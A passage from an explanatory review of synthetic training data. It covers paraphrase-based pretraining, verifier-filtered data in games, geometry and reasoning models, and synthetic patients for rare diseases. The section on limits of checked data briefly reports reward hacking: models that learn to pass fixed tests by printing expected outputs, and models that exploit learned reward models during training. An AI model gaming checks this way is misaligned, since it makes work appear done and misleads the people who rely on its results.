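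Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested this directly. They trained students with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, for which the compute-optimal amounts of text are 8, 22 and 40 billion tokens. Each student received only a tenth of its optimal amount from DCLM. This simulates a future in which compute has grown a hundredfold and developers need ten times as much text, more than Epoch AI's forecast suggests they could find.

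As a baseline, each student trained repeatedly on the same text until its loss on a separate reference set stopped improving, which took the smallest student about 14 passes. Niklas Muennighoff and others had found in 2023 that the benefit of repetition shrinks after about four passes. Even so, the smallest student's 0.8 billion tokens were worth 6.6 billion effective tokens (different tokens seen once), about eight times the actual number. For the other two students, the factors were seven and a little over five.

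Yu and Xiong's method, SynPro, adds rewritten text to the repeated text. The generator starts as a 1-billion-parameter open model, OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which paraphrases each document and turns it into questions and answers. When the student stops improving, Yu and Xiong retrain the generator by reinforcement learning, have it rewrite the same documents again, and add the new versions to the pool. The gains stopped after three rounds.

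The generator receives three rewards during this training. The first is a quality score for each output from a small model trained to grade text. The second is for faithfulness, which requires a paraphrase to stay close to the source in meaning and structure and be at most 25% longer. The third comes from a small classifier that checks that each question is on topic and that the source supports the answer.

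The third reward, influence, estimates how much a passage x would help the student at its current stage. The direct way to measure this would be to train the student on x and see how far its loss falls on the reference set R. Let g_x and g_R be the gradients, the directions in parameter space in which the loss on x and on R rises fastest. A small training step of size η on x moves the parameters by −ηg_x, which changes the loss on R by about

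−η (g_x · g_R).

A step on R changes the loss on x by the same amount, because the product is the same in either order. Yu and Xiong therefore train a copy of the student on R once and score each passage by how much its loss fell:

influence(x) = loss on x before training on R − loss on x after.

This takes two loss measurements per passage and no further training, so they can score passages in bulk.

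| Student | Real text available | Effective tokens, repetition | Effective tokens, SynPro | Ratio | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 | 79% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 | 106% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 | 124% |

The last column compares SynPro with unlimited real text. On nine benchmarks, the smallest student averaged 46.8% with repetition, 50.3% with SynPro, and 51.2% with the same total number of tokens of real text, none of it repeated. SynPro therefore closed 79% of the gap between repetition and unlimited real text. The two larger students did better with SynPro than with unlimited real text.

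Yu and Xiong then removed one part of the method at a time for the smallest student. The share of the gap it recovered fell to 26% without the quality reward, 39% without the faithfulness reward and 52% without the influence reward. It fell to 57% when they kept only the latest round's synthetic text, which fits the experiments in which accumulating data did better than replacing it.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of the generator's questions and answers that the faithfulness classifier rated as faithful from 35% to 96%. But the same classifier had supplied the reward, so the generator had been trained to score well on it. A separate check on the names in each output showed a smaller improvement, with the share of outputs scoring above 80% rising from 62% to 76%.

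### How much of the gain is real

The effective-token figures look more precise than they are. Benchmark scores rise very slowly once a small model has trained on tens of billions of tokens, so a small difference in score translates into a huge difference in effective tokens. When Yu and Xiong gave the smallest student 15% of its compute-optimal text instead of 10%, its score with SynPro rose from 50.3% to 51.8%. Its effective tokens doubled to 67.6 billion, more than the 61.2 billion it had trained on.

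The benchmarks also favour this kind of data, because most of them use short questions and SynPro trains on short questions and answers. Its reference set, a collection of instruction tasks called FLAN, also rewards text that helps with such tasks, although Yu and Xiong made sure it did not overlap with the benchmarks. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro's lead over unlimited real text depends entirely on one test, CommonsenseQA, where it led by 5.2 points. It trailed on five of the other eight tests. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a text, SynPro recovered only 42% to 49% of the gap at all three model sizes.

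A stricter measure is the loss on ordinary web text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2026) used it to evaluate models with 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens of real text. Their baseline, which repeated the real text, was strong because they had carefully tuned the number of passes and other settings. It reached a loss of 3.55. They then had Llama 3.1 8B paraphrase every document up to 32 times. The loss fell as the number of paraphrases increased and levelled off at about 3.41.

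To convert that into an amount of text, they used a curve fitted to models trained on different amounts of real data D:

loss = 1.89 + 1.30 / D^0.23.

Solving for D shows that reaching 3.41 instead of 3.55 takes (1.66/1.52)^(1/0.23) times as much real text, or about 1.5 times (Kim and colleagues give 1.48). The 32 paraphrases of each document came to about 3.7 billion tokens and helped about as much as another 100 million tokens of real text would have.

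On held-out web text, the 1.1-billion-parameter student's loss was 2.855 with repetition and 2.771 with SynPro. Applying the same curve to these losses again gives a factor of about 1.5, far below the 3.7 estimated from the benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the curve comes from a different training recipe, but it suggests that rewriting helps a model answer questions much more than it helps it predict new text.

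Kim and colleagues gained more from the paraphrases by joining all versions of a document into one long text, which they call a megadoc. This raised the factor from 1.48 to 1.64. Megadocs worked best with the real document at the end, perhaps because predicting a detailed original from vaguer paraphrases is harder and more useful than the reverse. Megadocs also let the student make up to 32 passes over the real text before it began to overfit, compared with 16 for separate paraphrases.

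In another version, the generator inserted passages of reasoning between the parts of each document, which gave a factor of 1.80. The generator's instructions included adding missing background knowledge, so this version is not grounded generation, and some of the gain may come from distillation.

### The generator's own reading

Distillation could also explain part of the other gains. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the students in the megadocs experiment. Even its careful paraphrases can pass on some of what it learned, for example by correcting an error or choosing a more precise term. A developer whose generator was trained only on the scarce text would not get that help.

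Kim and colleagues argue that distillation is not the main cause, because a student with 1.5 billion parameters gained more from the same paraphrases than one with 300 million. They reason that a stronger student has less to learn from the generator. But the larger student was trained on the same 200 million tokens, so it was still far behind Llama.

Better evidence comes from experiments that use the same model as generator and student. Kim and colleagues describe one from 2025 by Suhas Kotha, Ludwig Schmidt and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about a 1.3-million-token collection of articles. Repeated training on the articles raised its accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its own paraphrases of them raised it by 16.6%. The generator had no information that the student lacked, so the gain came from the rewriting.

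Yu and Xiong ran a similar test within SynPro. They replaced OLMo2 as the generator with the 400-million-parameter student that had trained by repetition, after teaching it to follow instructions. The new student recovered 68% of the gap, compared with 79% for the standard version. Some outside information still came from the instruction data and from the models that judged quality and faithfulness, though those models supplied only scores, which carry far less information than written passages.

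Rewriting also seems to add something that freely sampled text does not. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of many models, which lowers the loss towards a limit. That limit was 3.31 for models trained only on the real text and 3.32 for models also trained on text freely sampled from an earlier model. With paraphrases it was at least 0.12 lower, although Llama's outside knowledge may have contributed.

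### How small the generator can be

Niklaus and colleagues found almost no benefit from using generators larger than about 1 billion parameters. When Gemma 3 models wrote maths problems, the average score was 13.80 for a generator of 270 million parameters, 15.31 for 1 billion, 14.68 for 12 billion and 14.76 for 27 billion. The pattern was similar for students of up to 6.2 billion parameters. One exception was ReWire's instructions, which require the generator to plan before it rewrites. They worked better with a generator of 4 billion parameters than with one of 1 billion.

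Small generators save a lot of computing. Hugging Face used SmolLM2 1.7B to generate its finished dataset, FinePhrase, which has 486 billion tokens and took about 14,700 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. ReWire's 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 hours with Llama 3.3 70B.

Kim and colleagues' paper appears to contradict this. It reports that in Kotha's experiment, paraphrases from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were useless and sometimes harmful, while those from the 8-billion-parameter model worked well. But at Hugging Face, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did fine as a generator, and student models trained on its output averaged 14.79, a point above DCLM.

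The generator's accuracy mattered much more in Kotha's experiment than in Hugging Face's. Kotha's questions were about details of particular articles, so a paraphrase that got a detail wrong taught the wrong answer. The synthetic text was also about 650 times as long as the articles, which gave errors many chances to recur. Hugging Face used rewritten text for only half of a general training set, and its tests did not depend on any particular page. Its student models even learned from maths problems with wrong answers. A small model can evidently produce useful training text before it can reliably preserve facts.

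Training the generator seems to close much of this gap. Reinforcement learning raised the share of faithful questions and answers from SynPro's 1-billion-parameter model from 35% to 96%. *RePro* (2025), an earlier project by Yu and Xiong, trained a 4-billion-parameter generator for quality and faithfulness, and it outperformed WRAP's 7-billion-parameter model and ReWire's 70-billion-parameter one. Both groups agree that very large generators are unnecessary. In Kotha's experiment, increasing the generator from 8 to 70 billion parameters made no significant difference.

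### Which large models use it

Several large open models have trained on synthetic text during pretraining. Niklaus and colleagues report that phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Arcee AI's 2026 model Trinity Large used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. The DatologyAI team that made BeyondWeb co-wrote Trinity Large's technical report. Kim and colleagues add Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3.

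Not all of this text is rewritten. Phi-4, for instance, trained on far more text generated in other ways than on rewritten web pages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training data for outsiders to tell how much rewritten text their strongest models were trained on.

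## Generated data that a program can check

The exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote for phi-1 had a high error rate, and phi-1 was trained on them anyway. In mathematics, programming and games, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so the developer can discard wrong answers before training. These checks add information that the generator lacked, so the data processing inequality no longer rules out a gain.

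Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. A checker that accepts only right answers leaves 200 examples, all of them correct, so the developer pays for five answers to get one good example. Now suppose the checker also accepts 10% of the wrong answers by mistake. It lets through 200 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and only 71% of the resulting set is correct. If a share a of the answers is right and the checker wrongly accepts a share f of the rest, then

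share correct after checking = a / (a + (1 − a)f).

When the questions are harder, a much smaller share of the answers the same checker accepts are correct. If the model gets only 2% of questions right, 17% of the accepted answers are correct. A second checker with the same error rate would cut the 80 accepted wrong answers in the first example to 8 and raise the correct share to 96%, but only if the two checkers make unrelated mistakes.

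### The rules of a game

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. The network started with random parameters, so its first games were close to random.

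Before each move, the program simulated 800 continuations, mostly through moves that the network rated highly. It then chose a move with probability proportional to how often the simulations had tried it. When the game ended, the program scored it under the rules as a win, a draw or a loss. Training brought the network's forecasts closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The updated network then played the next games.

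The search also used the rules to work out which positions could follow from a move. It gave the network a target for each move, which is more detailed feedback than a single result for dozens of moves. Because the network played better with the search than without it, each round of training had a slightly stronger player to imitate.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips to generate the games and only 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

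Like AlphaZero, the language models in Wang and colleagues' chain trained only on model output, but their errors built up over 40 generations. AlphaZero's did not, because misjudging a position tends to lose games, and the rules determine who lost. Few subjects have a verifier as good as the rules of chess, which are complete, take almost no computation to apply and always give the correct result.

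### Theorems from a symbolic engine

Few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can read, so Trinh, Wu and colleagues (*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, 2024) generated them for AlphaGeometry with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of deduction. They drew nearly a billion random sets of premises, such as a triangle with a few extra points. The engine derived every fact it could from each set, and a second program traced each fact back to the premises and steps it needed, which gave a theorem and its proof. This method produces only correct proofs. After removing duplicates, the group had more than 100 million proofs.

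Many olympiad problems need a point or line that the problem doesn't mention, and the engine cannot invent one. Suppose triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and D is the midpoint of BC. From these premises the engine can prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The proof uses D but the conclusion doesn't mention it, so Trinh and colleagues moved D out of the premises and into the proof, as a construction step. A language model trained on such proofs learns to suggest points like D. About 9% of the generated proofs had such a step.

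To solve a problem, the engine first derives what it can. If that is not enough, the language model adds one construction and the engine tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The engine alone solved 14, and it solved 18 with construction rules designed by people. When trained on a fifth of the synthetic data, AlphaGeometry still solved 21.

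The best earlier method, Wu's method, had solved only ten, but that comparison overstates the benefit of the synthetic data. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) combined Wu's method, which turns geometry into algebra, with rule-based deduction. The combination solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem and no training data. AlphaGeometry's lead over methods without learning was therefore four problems. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27, so the trained model and the algebra solved partly different problems.

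Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, trained the next version on about ten times as much synthetic data. It solved 84% of all the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. They also changed the language model, the search and the engine, which became over 300 times faster, so the extra data explains only part of the improvement. Generating more theorems in the engine's language would not help with the 12% of problems that the language could not express, including those on three-dimensional figures and inequalities. A later system, TongGeometry, extracted 6 billion problems, according to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025).

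### Known answers and tests

Most subjects have no symbolic engine, but many have questions with known answers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such answers to select which of a model's written reasoning to train it on. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it reason through 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it. The tuned model then answered the questions again, and they repeated the cycle until scores stopped rising.

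A question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to this loop. For those questions, the group put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asked the model for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint from the training example. This raised the final score from 68.8% to 72.5%. After fine-tuning on the answers alone, GPT-J scored 60.0% and a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger scored 73.0%.

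Multiple-choice answers are a weak check on reasoning, because a blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time. GPT-J scored 36.6% before this training. It would get about that score if it reasoned soundly on 21% of the questions and guessed on the rest, and then 43% of the accepted reasoning would come from lucky guesses. Addition is a stricter test, since a wrong step nearly always gives a wrong total. After 16 rounds, the model added numbers of up to five digits correctly 89.5% of the time, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give the answer directly.

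DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the same kind of check on a far larger scale in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pretrained model and trained it by reinforcement learning. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compared mathematical answers with the known ones and ran code against tests. A right answer earned a reward r of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for using the required format. The training procedure then compared each answer with the other 15:

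advantage = (r − average of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16.

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whereas a model trained with STaR learns nothing from a wrong answer. But if all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the question.

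The run lasted 10,400 steps and generated about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company's question set for this kind of training had about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic.

This first model, R1-Zero, often mixed languages and gave answers that were hard to read. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek picked out R1-Zero's correct and readable answers to a few thousand questions, had another model tidy them and people check the results, and used them as ordinary training data. A later stage used about 800,000 examples, a mixture of selected model answers and general material, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

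Some of the tests were synthetic too. DeepSeek had 7,655 problems from programming contests but not the contests' hidden tests, so a model wrote programs that generated new tests. To make these reliable, the team checked them against people's past submissions, dropping any test that a known correct solution failed and keeping sets of tests that caught known wrong solutions.

Guo and colleagues conclude that better reasoning requires hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. That is fair for the reasoning stage, but the starting model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books. A verifier can only pick out good answers if the generator sometimes produces them. In the STaR experiments, the older and weaker GPT-2 could not begin to improve this way, even on addition.

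DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean avoid this problem because a computer can check every step. By late 2026, computer-checked mathematics had moved from school competitions to famous open problems. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of which came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November post by the Xena Project.

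### How good the checker has to be

An imperfect checker can still be good enough. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out the limit for a simple case in which every example has one of two labels. The generator gives the wrong label with probability p. The checker accepts right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the student learns the correct rule if

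p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and learns exactly the opposite rule if p is above that limit. The condition is the same as (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that right labels must outnumber wrong ones among the accepted examples. Without a checker, the generator must therefore be right more than half the time. With a checker that wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers, the limit is 0.91. A generator that is wrong 80% of the time is still good enough, and a set that is 71% correct can teach the right rule.

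Feng and colleagues also tried this on a small network that calculates eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space. After training on 200,000 real examples, the network got within 1% of the right values for 20.2% of matrices. When they had it produce 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of matrices, but the network's own probabilities did not help pick it out, as the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time.

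They then trained new networks on the generator's answers. Ten million unchecked answers, 50 times the original dataset, produced a network less accurate than the generator. With an exact checker, accuracy nearly doubled. A checker that let some wrong answers through still helped until it accepted about 54% of them, when only a third of the training set was correct. The two-label formula puts that limit at 25%. The limit was probably higher on the real task because wrong eigenvalues scatter in many directions, while the two-label case has only one possible wrong label.

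Their last experiment used news summaries, where no exact check exists. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of the real summaries, had it summarise every article, and compared ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on. Choosing by word overlap with the human summaries worked best. A model trained on the eighth of the generated summaries with the most overlap beat one trained on all the human summaries. But this checker needed a human summary of every article, so it could not make up for missing ones.

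Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was no better than chance at choosing among Llama 2's summaries. Llama 2's own choices worked better, and the student trained on them outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues think that Llama 2 tended to pick summaries that are easy to learn from. The student also saw many articles that the generator had not trained on, so some new information came from the articles.

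### Repeated rounds of checking

One round of filtering can help even if the checker is biased, but many rounds pull the model towards the checker's bias. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved this for linear regression. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 0, the model's estimate is −0.5, and the checker is biased towards answers near 0.3. If each round halves the gap between the model and the checker, the estimates run −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, approaching 0.3. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and starts to rise only in the third round, so a developer who stopped after two rounds would see only the improvement.

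The gains can last for many rounds if the checker is good. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. In each round a second network, the verifier, scored the generated images for realism, and the group kept the best 10% for each digit. The final model reached a Fréchet inception distance of 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for the same kind of generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the retrained generator's output deteriorated badly.

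The best verifier had itself trained on all 60,000 real images, so this result does not show that 500 images can nearly replace 60,000. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and some of the models trained with them levelled off early or got worse. The method moved information from the verifier to the generator, which could be useful when an organisation can share a verifier but not its data.

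### Code models that review their own code

A developer without an outside checker might let the model judge its own output. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, June 2026) tested this with four code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 of them, with no new human code. One version of the experiment had no filter. Others used outside checks, which required the code to compile or rejected short and repetitive programs. In the self-review version, the model scored 20,000 of its own programs and kept the quarter it rated highest.

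The table gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. For the two kinds of filter, it shows the one that did best on each model.

| Model | Before | Round 5, no filter | Round 5, outside check | Round 5, self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
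| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every chain lost more than a third of its starting score. Song and colleagues explain the failure of self-review with a short proof. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that its review accepts it. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

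p(c)r(c) / Σ p(c′)r(c′),

where the sum runs over all programs c′. If the model gives all its own programs the same score, r is constant and cancels out, which leaves p(c). The review then has no effect, and the chain is the same as one without a filter. Some chains did move in this direction, with the model's ratings of its own code rising while fewer of its programs were correct.

Song and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that stable training needs outside verification. Self-review ended with the highest score for three of the four models, although it did worse on a second set of problems. The outside checks also never tested whether a program did what the task required. In the last round, about 90% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs passed the compile check, so even if every rejected program was wrong, the check could raise the share of correct ones by at most about a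 ninth. Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment is better evidence for outside verification, because its checker tested the answers themselves.

### Limits of checked data

Much of what people want models to do has no reliable checker. Guo and colleagues found it hard to build one for writing, and used models trained on preference ratings instead. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because attempts, though checkable, took so long to evaluate. Synthetic medical records are even harder to check, because no program can determine whether a made-up record describes a possible case.

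Models can also learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task. A program that prints the expected outputs will pass a fixed set of tests, so training will reward a model that writes one. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen models find ways to exploit them during long training. For the same reason, they used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps in the last stage of training R1. In a milder case, some of the reasoning that STaR accepted only asserted that the right answer had the property named in the question, without explaining why.

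Keeping only accepted answers also reduces variety. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by a common method 90% of the time and by a rare one 10% of the time. The common method succeeds on 50% of attempts and the rare one on 30%. Each round of filtering and retraining multiplies the odds of the rare method by 0.6, so after five rounds the model uses it less than 1% of the time. The model has then mostly stopped using a valid method that might have been the only one to work on some harder problem. Yi and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result by Ferbach and others, in which repeatedly selecting outputs by reward drives a model towards producing only the highest-scoring ones.

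Easy problems crowd out hard ones in much the same way. If a model makes 16 attempts at each question, a question it solves 80% of the time yields about 13 correct answers, while one it solves 2% of the time has a 72% chance of yielding none. Even AlphaGeometry's data, which needed no filtering, consisted mostly of short proofs. Only about one in 2,000 was longer than the average proof AlphaGeometry found for the olympiad problems.

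Developers can partly correct this by deciding in advance how much of each kind of example to keep. Yi and colleagues selected the best 10% separately for each digit because easy-to-draw digits would otherwise have made up most of the training set. Quotas don't help with questions the model never gets right. STaR's hints do, but only when someone already knows the answer.

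## Synthetic patients for rare diseases

Researchers can't check synthetic patients with the exact tests that worked in mathematics and games. They make them anyway because patients with rare diseases are scarce by definition. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, calls a disease rare if it affects fewer than 5 in 10,000 people (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Rare Diseases*). More than 300 million people have a rare disease, but a single hospital may see only a few dozen patients with any particular one.

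Patients with a rare disease live far apart, different hospitals hold their records, and privacy laws in Europe and the United States limit what those hospitals can share. In *Synthetic data generation*, Mendes, Barbar and Refaie (2025) argue that researchers could freely share a synthetic dataset with the same statistical patterns as the real records but no real people in it, and could make it as large as they need. However, a synthetic dataset can be good enough to share without being a substitute for data from more patients.

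### How to make a synthetic patient

The simplest common method is interpolation. A technique called SMOTE picks a patient with the disease, finds others with similar records, and creates a new patient at a point on the line between the first patient and one of the others. If one is 30 years old with a haemoglobin level of 8 and the other is 40 with a level of 10, a point three tenths of the way along gives a 33-year-old with a level of 8.6. This can produce impossible patients. If a disease has one form in infants and another in adults, interpolating between the two groups can create a teenager with a form of the disease that no real patient has.

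Neural networks learn the patterns of whole records or images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces fake records and another learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve through this competition. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild the record from them, so it can then generate new patient records from random numbers. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can generate a scan by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

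Autoencoders need fewer resources to train than GANs, which can end up generating only a few kinds of patient. Mendes and colleagues describe artificial genomes from a GAN in which half of the rare gene variants no longer varied. Rare cases are lost in a similar way when language models are trained in a chain, each on the previous one's output.

Researchers use these networks less often than the publicity suggests. *Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research* (Finetti, Roncaglia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 studies from 2018 to 2025, 70.3% of which used images. Simple alterations such as rotation made up 49.3% of the methods, and deep generative models 26.1%. Only 57% of the studies gave the size of the dataset either before or after enlargement, and fewer than a third gave both.

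The review reports that these techniques made models more robust. But it excluded failed attempts by design, so it cannot show how often the techniques fail.

### What 4,000 invented patients add to 40 real ones

If a hospital knows of 40 patients with a disease and 12 have seizures, the best estimate of the true rate of seizures in the disease is 30%. Its standard error, the typical error from seeing only 40 people, is √(0.3 × 0.7/40), or 7.2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 16% to 44%.

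A statistician now fits a model to the 40 patients and draws 4,000 synthetic ones from it. About 1,200 of them have seizures, and the same formula with 4,000 in place of 40 gives an interval of 29% to 31% for the seizure rate. But the synthetic patients add no evidence beyond the original 40, just as the million coin tosses generated from ten real ones added none.

The formula goes wrong because it treats the model's 30% as the truth. The new estimate contains two errors, one from seeing only n = 40 real patients and one from drawing only m = 4,000 synthetic ones. With p for the share, their variances add up to

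p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/m = [p(1 − p)/m] × (1 + m/n).

The correct standard error is therefore the naive one multiplied by √(1 + m/n). *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2023) derives this correction for a wide class of estimates. Here the factor is √101, or about 10, which widens the interval back to 16% to 44%.

| Data with 30% having seizures | Interval if every record counts as a patient | Interval that allows for the 40 patients behind it | How often the naive interval misses the true share |
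|---|---|---|---|
| 40 real patients | 16% to 44% | 16% to 44% | 5% |
| 40 synthetic | 16% to 44% | 10% to 50% | 17% |
| 400 synthetic | 26% to 34% | 15% to 45% | 55% |
| 4,000 synthetic | 29% to 31% | 16% to 44% | 85% |

Replacing the 40 real patients with 40 synthetic ones makes the valid interval wider. *On integrating the number of synthetic data sets m*, a 2022 paper on synthesis methods, notes more generally that a valid interval from synthetic data is wider than the one from the original data, so a narrower one must be wrong.

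The same limit follows from Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. For a share p estimated from n patients, it is n/(p(1 − p)), or about 190 for the 40 patients, so the standard error cannot be smaller than 1/√190, the 7.2 points above. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves that a synthetic sample never holds more Fisher information than the real sample it was generated from. It also warns that anyone who analyses a synthetic dataset needs to know how many real patients it came from. Many of the studies in Finetti's review left such numbers out.

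Even the corrected interval can be too narrow. Decruyenaere and colleagues simulated patients with an age, disease stage, biomarker, treatment and outcome, then made synthetic versions with classical statistical models, GANs and autoencoders. False positives remained too common after the correction when the data came from GANs or autoencoders. These networks smooth their training data to avoid memorising it, which causes a bias that shrinks slowly as the number of real patients grows.

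### A narrower interval for a drug dose

The problem also arises outside simulations. Eculizumab, a drug for several rare diseases, blocks an immune protein called C5 and costs about $700,000 per patient a year. Doctors commonly aim for a concentration of 50 to 100 micrograms per millilitre of blood, but there is little evidence for that range. *Data-augmented machine learning refines the effective-concentration estimate for eculizumab* (Fernández, Alfonso-González and colleagues, 2026) uses 390 measurements from published trials to estimate the concentration at which full blocking of C5 becomes more likely than not.

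The estimate from the real training data was 345 micrograms, with an interval from 275 to 454 (a width of 178.6). The researchers then added up to eight synthetic measurements for each real one. Accuracy did not improve significantly, but the interval shrank to a width of 15.1, which they describe as a genuine benefit.

Most of the shrinkage comes from how Fernández and colleagues calculated the interval. They used a bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on thousands of random resamples of the data to see how much the answer moves, but they resampled only the real measurements and left the synthetic ones fixed. At eight to one, real measurements are a ninth of the total, so resampling them moves the answer only about a ninth as much, and a ninth of 178.6 is 19.8. They did this because resampling everything would shrink the interval trivially, but that would have shrunk it only to about a third.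 To capture the real uncertainty, they would have had to refit the generator to every resample.

Meanwhile the estimate moved from 345 to 311, towards the 301 that synthetic measurements alone gave. That shift is more than twice the width of the final interval. The researchers had also trained the generator on all 390 measurements, including the 78 they held out for testing. Their main finding, that full blocking takes far more than 100 micrograms, still holds because the real data alone support it. They do not recommend a new dose.

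### Where a real gain can come from

A generator can add information if it has learned from data beyond the 40 patients. Itan and Itan describe a typical plan in *Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health* (2026). A clinic with a few dozen cases of a rare immunodeficiency trains a generator on all its immunodeficiency patients. It then generates synthetic records that match the rare disease and uses them to choose and tune a classifier. The final training and testing use only real patients. The clinic's other patients help only as far as their diseases resemble the rare one.

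*Modelling Stochastic Sensor Noise* tested this on a more common problem, outlining scar tissue on heart scans. The researchers trained a diffusion model on data from 600 other patients, then used its synthetic scans to supplement different amounts of real training data. With 100 real cases, the synthetic scans improved the outlines substantially. With 300 they made little difference, and with 600 they made the outlines worse.

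Synthetic patients can also be built from recorded medical knowledge. Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, lists the signs of each one, and the Human Phenotype Ontology gives those signs standard names. A program can pick a disease, sample some of its signs and write them up as a case. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes 34,666 cases made this way, with unrelated symptoms added at random because real patients have those too. *Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions* describes a method that also removes some of the true signs or makes them vaguer, as can happen in a hurried clinic.

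Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this approach in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. They trained RaDaR, a language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests five possible diseases, on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. To measure what the synthetic cases contributed, they also trained smaller models on real cases, synthetic cases or both. Adding synthetic cases raised accuracy most, by 7.31 percentage points, for diseases with no real case in the training set. A model trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.08%, slightly above the 37.58% of a model trained only on real ones.

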